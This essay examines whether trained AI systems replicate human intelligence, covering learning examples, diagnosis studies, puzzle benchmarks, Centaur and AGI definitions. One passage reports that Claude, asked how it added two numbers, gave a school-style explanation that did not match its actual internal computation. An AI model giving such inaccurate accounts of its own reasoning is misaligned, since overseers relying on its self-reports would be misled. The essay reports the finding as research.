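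In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states required would last only about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds in a warm brain. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation and estimated up to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, which is still less time than a neuron takes to fire. Even longer-lasting states would not show that the brain does anything a computer cannot calculate, so most of Penrose's case for non-computable physics still depends on the Gödel argument.

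Another possible objection is that physical quantities may vary continuously, while a computer stores a limited number of digits. This would matter if thinking depended on unlimited precision, which is very unlikely given how noisy the brain's signals are. A computer can imitate the noise with random numbers.

The argument is therefore strong, but it shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it or whether a real machine could run it. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they are right about this distinction.

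Other results in theoretical computer science have the same limitation. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* points out that this does not show that a network will generalise as people do. The paper also discusses AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that might explain its experience, which no real computer can do.

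A working machine could settle the question without a proof. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone proves formally that such a system is possible.

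## Does machine learning reproduce human cognition or only its results?

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers score well, so nobody needs a theory of the skill it learns. Turing's child machine and Sutton's Bitter Lesson both pointed towards this approach. Trained systems now do many tasks that nobody could write rules for, but they learn differently from people and fail at different things.

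### Learning to tell "ba" from "pa"

English speakers hear the difference between "ba" and "pa" at once, but few can say what it is. The lips move in the same way for both. The main difference is the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate, which is usually shorter for "ba".

Suppose a programmer has eight recordings, and a listener has labelled each one. The four "ba" sounds have delays of 0, 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, and the four "pa" sounds have delays of 20, 40, 50 and 60. They overlap because some people speak faster than others. A network with a single unit takes the delay x, in hundredths of a second, and calculates the probability that the sound is "pa":

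p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(wx + b)</sup>)

The network's two parameters, w and b, both start at zero, so at first it gives every recording a probability of one half. After each recording, the program adjusts them:

change in w = 0.1 × (y − p) × x

change in b = 0.1 × (y − p)

Here y is 1 if the listener heard "pa" and 0 if the listener heard "ba". For a "pa" with a delay of 60 milliseconds, y − p is 0.5, so w rises to 0.3 and b to 0.05. The network then computes a 59% chance of "pa" for a "ba" with a delay of 10 milliseconds. That is too high, so the program lowers w to 0.24 and b to −0.01.

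After many passes through the recordings, w settles near 0.94 and b near −2.81. The network now favours "pa" whenever the delay is longer than about 30 milliseconds, a boundary it learned from the recordings. It gets six of the eight recordings right, missing only the "ba" with the longest delay and the "pa" with the shortest.

The programmer did have to know that the delay mattered. Larger networks remove even this requirement by taking in the sound wave itself, as thousands of numbers a second, and passing it through many layers of units. Training by backpropagation adjusts every layer, so it can find both the useful measurements and the boundary between the sounds.

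Language models learn in a similar way from text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. If training raises that probability from 10% to 50%, the penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Developers then often train the model further by rewarding correct answers or programs that pass tests.

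### What people still have to specify

Somebody still has to choose the data, the objective that training optimises, and a test of whether the result is good enough. In the "ba" and "pa" example, the listener's labels are the standard, so a network trained on careless labels would learn the listener's mistakes.

Designers also choose the form of the input and the structure of the network. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that solves puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to six examples of a hidden rule, such as completing a pattern or moving objects as if gravity pulled them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The designers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network and altered existing training examples to create more. With only 75 million parameters and about four hours on one chip, the network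 solved about 76% of the puzzles. It solved about 17% of a harder set, so the designers' choices had not given it a general ability to find rules.

Specifying the test can take more work than building such a network. The software company Cognition tests whether maintainers of open-source projects would accept code written by AI. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers helped create the test and that each task took about 40 hours, which comes to about 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. The criteria include faults that would make a maintainer reject the code outright. Experts can apparently write down much of what makes a solution unacceptable, even if they cannot write rules for producing a good one.

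### Why nobody can read the rules off a large network

Anyone can recover the one-unit network's boundary of 30 milliseconds by dividing 2.81 by 0.94. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters. Reading them at one a second would take about 2,200 years and explain very little, because each parameter contributes to many different outputs and its effect depends on the others. Training scores only the outputs, so it doesn't particularly favor parameters that form rules people could read.

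Asking a model how it works is not a reliable way to find out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model for its method, its reply described carrying the one, as schools teach it. That explanation matched the ones in its training text but not the steps that had produced the answer. Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge applies here too, since the model can do more than it can accurately report.

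### Diagnosing patients

AI systems have proved famous theorems, and they now match or beat skilled people in parts of medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents imitate a medical consultation. It starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its possible diagnoses as the answers arrive.

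IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests it ordered would also have cost one-third to one-half as much.

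Most of this ability came from the language model inside the system. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the complex cases with only a short prompt. Adding the team of agents raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 by about $3,000. The agents improved the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

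The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. Specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, but the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. They also never saw a patient. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, all exchanges were in writing, and a program could invent an answer when the case file did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected 13 of the recorded diagnoses, so some of the unreviewed diagnoses may be wrong too.

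Another study tested an OpenAI model on real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Both studies are strong evidence that AI can find the right diagnosis from the information in a file, but neither shows whether patients recover better when doctors use it. Microsoft plans to test its system with consenting patients at the same hospital.

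### Writing software and running a business

The systems can complete software projects that would occupy a team of engineers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days. The resulting operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own file storage, windows and login screen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

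Models score lower on tests of whether experts would accept their work. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, the newer version of Cognition's test. On FrontierSWE v2, which tests longer programming work, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times. On AutomationBench, a test of business procedures, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 53.9%.

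Reliability is a further weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The article also describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without proper checks, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

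### Puzzles without instructions

Sceptics have long suspected that trained systems mostly repeat patterns from their data and would fail at anything new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests this. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

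| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | below 1% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rise may overstate progress somewhat, because the organisers made the scoring more lenient. They originally compared each AI with the second-best human player, but now compare it with more typical human play. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the original method gave too much weight to luck.

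In the standard test (first column), the model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. With the developer's features (second column), it also keeps its hidden reasoning. People remember their reasoning while they play, so in this respect the second column is the fairer comparison with a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless argues that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions.

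About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. With its memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who finished the level, which makes the result more impressive.

Astra also wrote down the rules it found. In one game, its notes included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", shorthand for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in sequence. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs for each game, including one that solved mazes and another that predicted how patrols would move. Astra, a trained system, was writing rules by itself that Cyc's staff would have written by hand, although for worlds small enough to have a complete set of rules.

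Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This suggests that some of the gain in July came from training on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems at work. ARC Prize does not regard the high scores as proof of AGI.

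### How much language a learner needs

A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per fragment. That is about 110,000 times as many words as the child encounters.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. Llama learned many languages, programming and a large share of recorded knowledge, while the child learned mostly to speak and understand one or two languages. The child also learned from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and started with a brain that evolution had shaped. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries have matched far larger models on some tests of grammar, so learning grammar may not require many more words than a child hears, though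 learning everything else from text alone seems to require far more.

Astra's success at puzzle games shows that a trained model can also learn quickly. It worked out a new game in few actions, but only after enormous training, much as an adult brings years of experience to the same game. The two differ greatly in how much experience they need to reach that point.

### Learning on the job

A person who learns something at work on Monday usually still knows it on Friday. Most language models store what they learned in parameters that stay fixed while people use the models. New information goes into the text the model is processing, or into files it can search later. Once that text is gone, the model is as it was before, unless its developer trains it again.

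Huxiu points out that Astra discards its puzzle notation after use, so it does not build up skill from one task to the next. Better note-keeping can partly make up for this. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the ARC Prize's 2026 competition by giving a model a full record of what it had seen and done, along with code to search it. A file can record which supplier delivers late or how a customer likes to be addressed, but the judgement a person develops over a year in a job is much harder to write down, for the same reasons that it was hard to write rules for an expert's work.

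### Moving and seeing

AI systems are quickly getting better at physical tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test that uses a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.2 beat most systems designed to control robots, although it had no explicit training on some of the tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

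Moravec's paradox still holds, however. Sorting parts is a single repetitive job in a setting arranged for it, and the best general model still failed at about a third of the simulated work. Seeing can also be difficult for machines. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that a leading model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time in early 2026, although models were beating people on doctoral-level science questions.

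### Can a language model imitate a mind?

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to make a trained model behave like a person, mistakes included. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The data covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices in tests of memory, learning and decision-making. In one common type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn from experience which pays best. The researchers turned each experiment into text and trained the model to predict what the person did next.

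The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen. Its average penalty, the same −ln p used to train language models, was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment. Centaur therefore gave a person's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around an experiment or the number of options.

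*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that Centaur's creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, the kind Newell called for in 1973. They take its close match with human behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat like a mind. They also found that its internal activity became more like human brain activity after training.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects this reasoning. It argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. The same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from people. A model of human memory should also have human limits, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

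The critics are right that good predictions do not make Centaur a theory of the mind. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it is a simulation of people's choices, and its training did not require it to emulate the causes of those choices. It can still help psychologists build a theory. If Centaur predicts choices better than an existing theory does, people's behaviour has some regularity that the theory does not account for, and researchers can look for it.

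### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead compares AI with people using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of them, gave each up to ten points, and defined a total of 100 as the level of a well-educated adult.

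| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

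These scores date from October 2025, before GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, and the puzzle results suggest that a current model would reason better. The most striking score is the zero for storing memories. The tests for this include recalling the gist of a story later and continuing to follow a person's preferences without reminders. The retrieval score is low partly because that category also tests whether a model makes up facts.

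*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies one strength of the method: psychologists had already drawn up the list of abilities, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a particular system lacks. But it also points out that a system can cover many abilities and still not cope with new conditions. It finds the definition unclear about whether a system has to act on its own or only respond to prompts.

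Other critics object to adding up the points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average. Using the geometric mean instead, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would reduce GPT-5's 57% to zero.

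That seems too harsh, because some people have had the same gap. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could hardly form any new long-term memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had no general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which suggests how much this ability matters for living and working independently.

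### Does it matter how a machine gets the answer?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers were more doubtful, partly because Astra's best puzzle score depended on OpenAI's own memory software.

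People who care mainly about performance think the method is irrelevant. A patient needs the right diagnosis, whether or not the system reasons like a doctor. People also use different methods to do mental arithmetic or find their way around a city, and nobody concludes that some of them lack intelligence. Carlsmith's input-output standard also ignores the method. By that standard, machine learning has reproduced a large part of human intelligence, but not yet the ability to learn a job over months or handle an ordinary range of physical work.

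On the opposing view, a system that reaches the same answers by other means has imitated human intelligence without replicating it. One practical reason for this view is that two methods can give the same answers to every question in a test and different answers to the next one, so a high score is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Someone who can answer doctoral-level science questions can almost certainly read a clock, but a language model that can answer them may not be able to. Tests on unfamiliar problems can settle this part of the dispute, and models have recently done much better on them than most sceptics expected.

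The other reason is that psychologists want to explain how a person recognises a face or weighs up a risk. They cannot learn this from a machine that does it differently, even if the machine never makes a mistake, because such a machine shows only that there is more than one way to do it.
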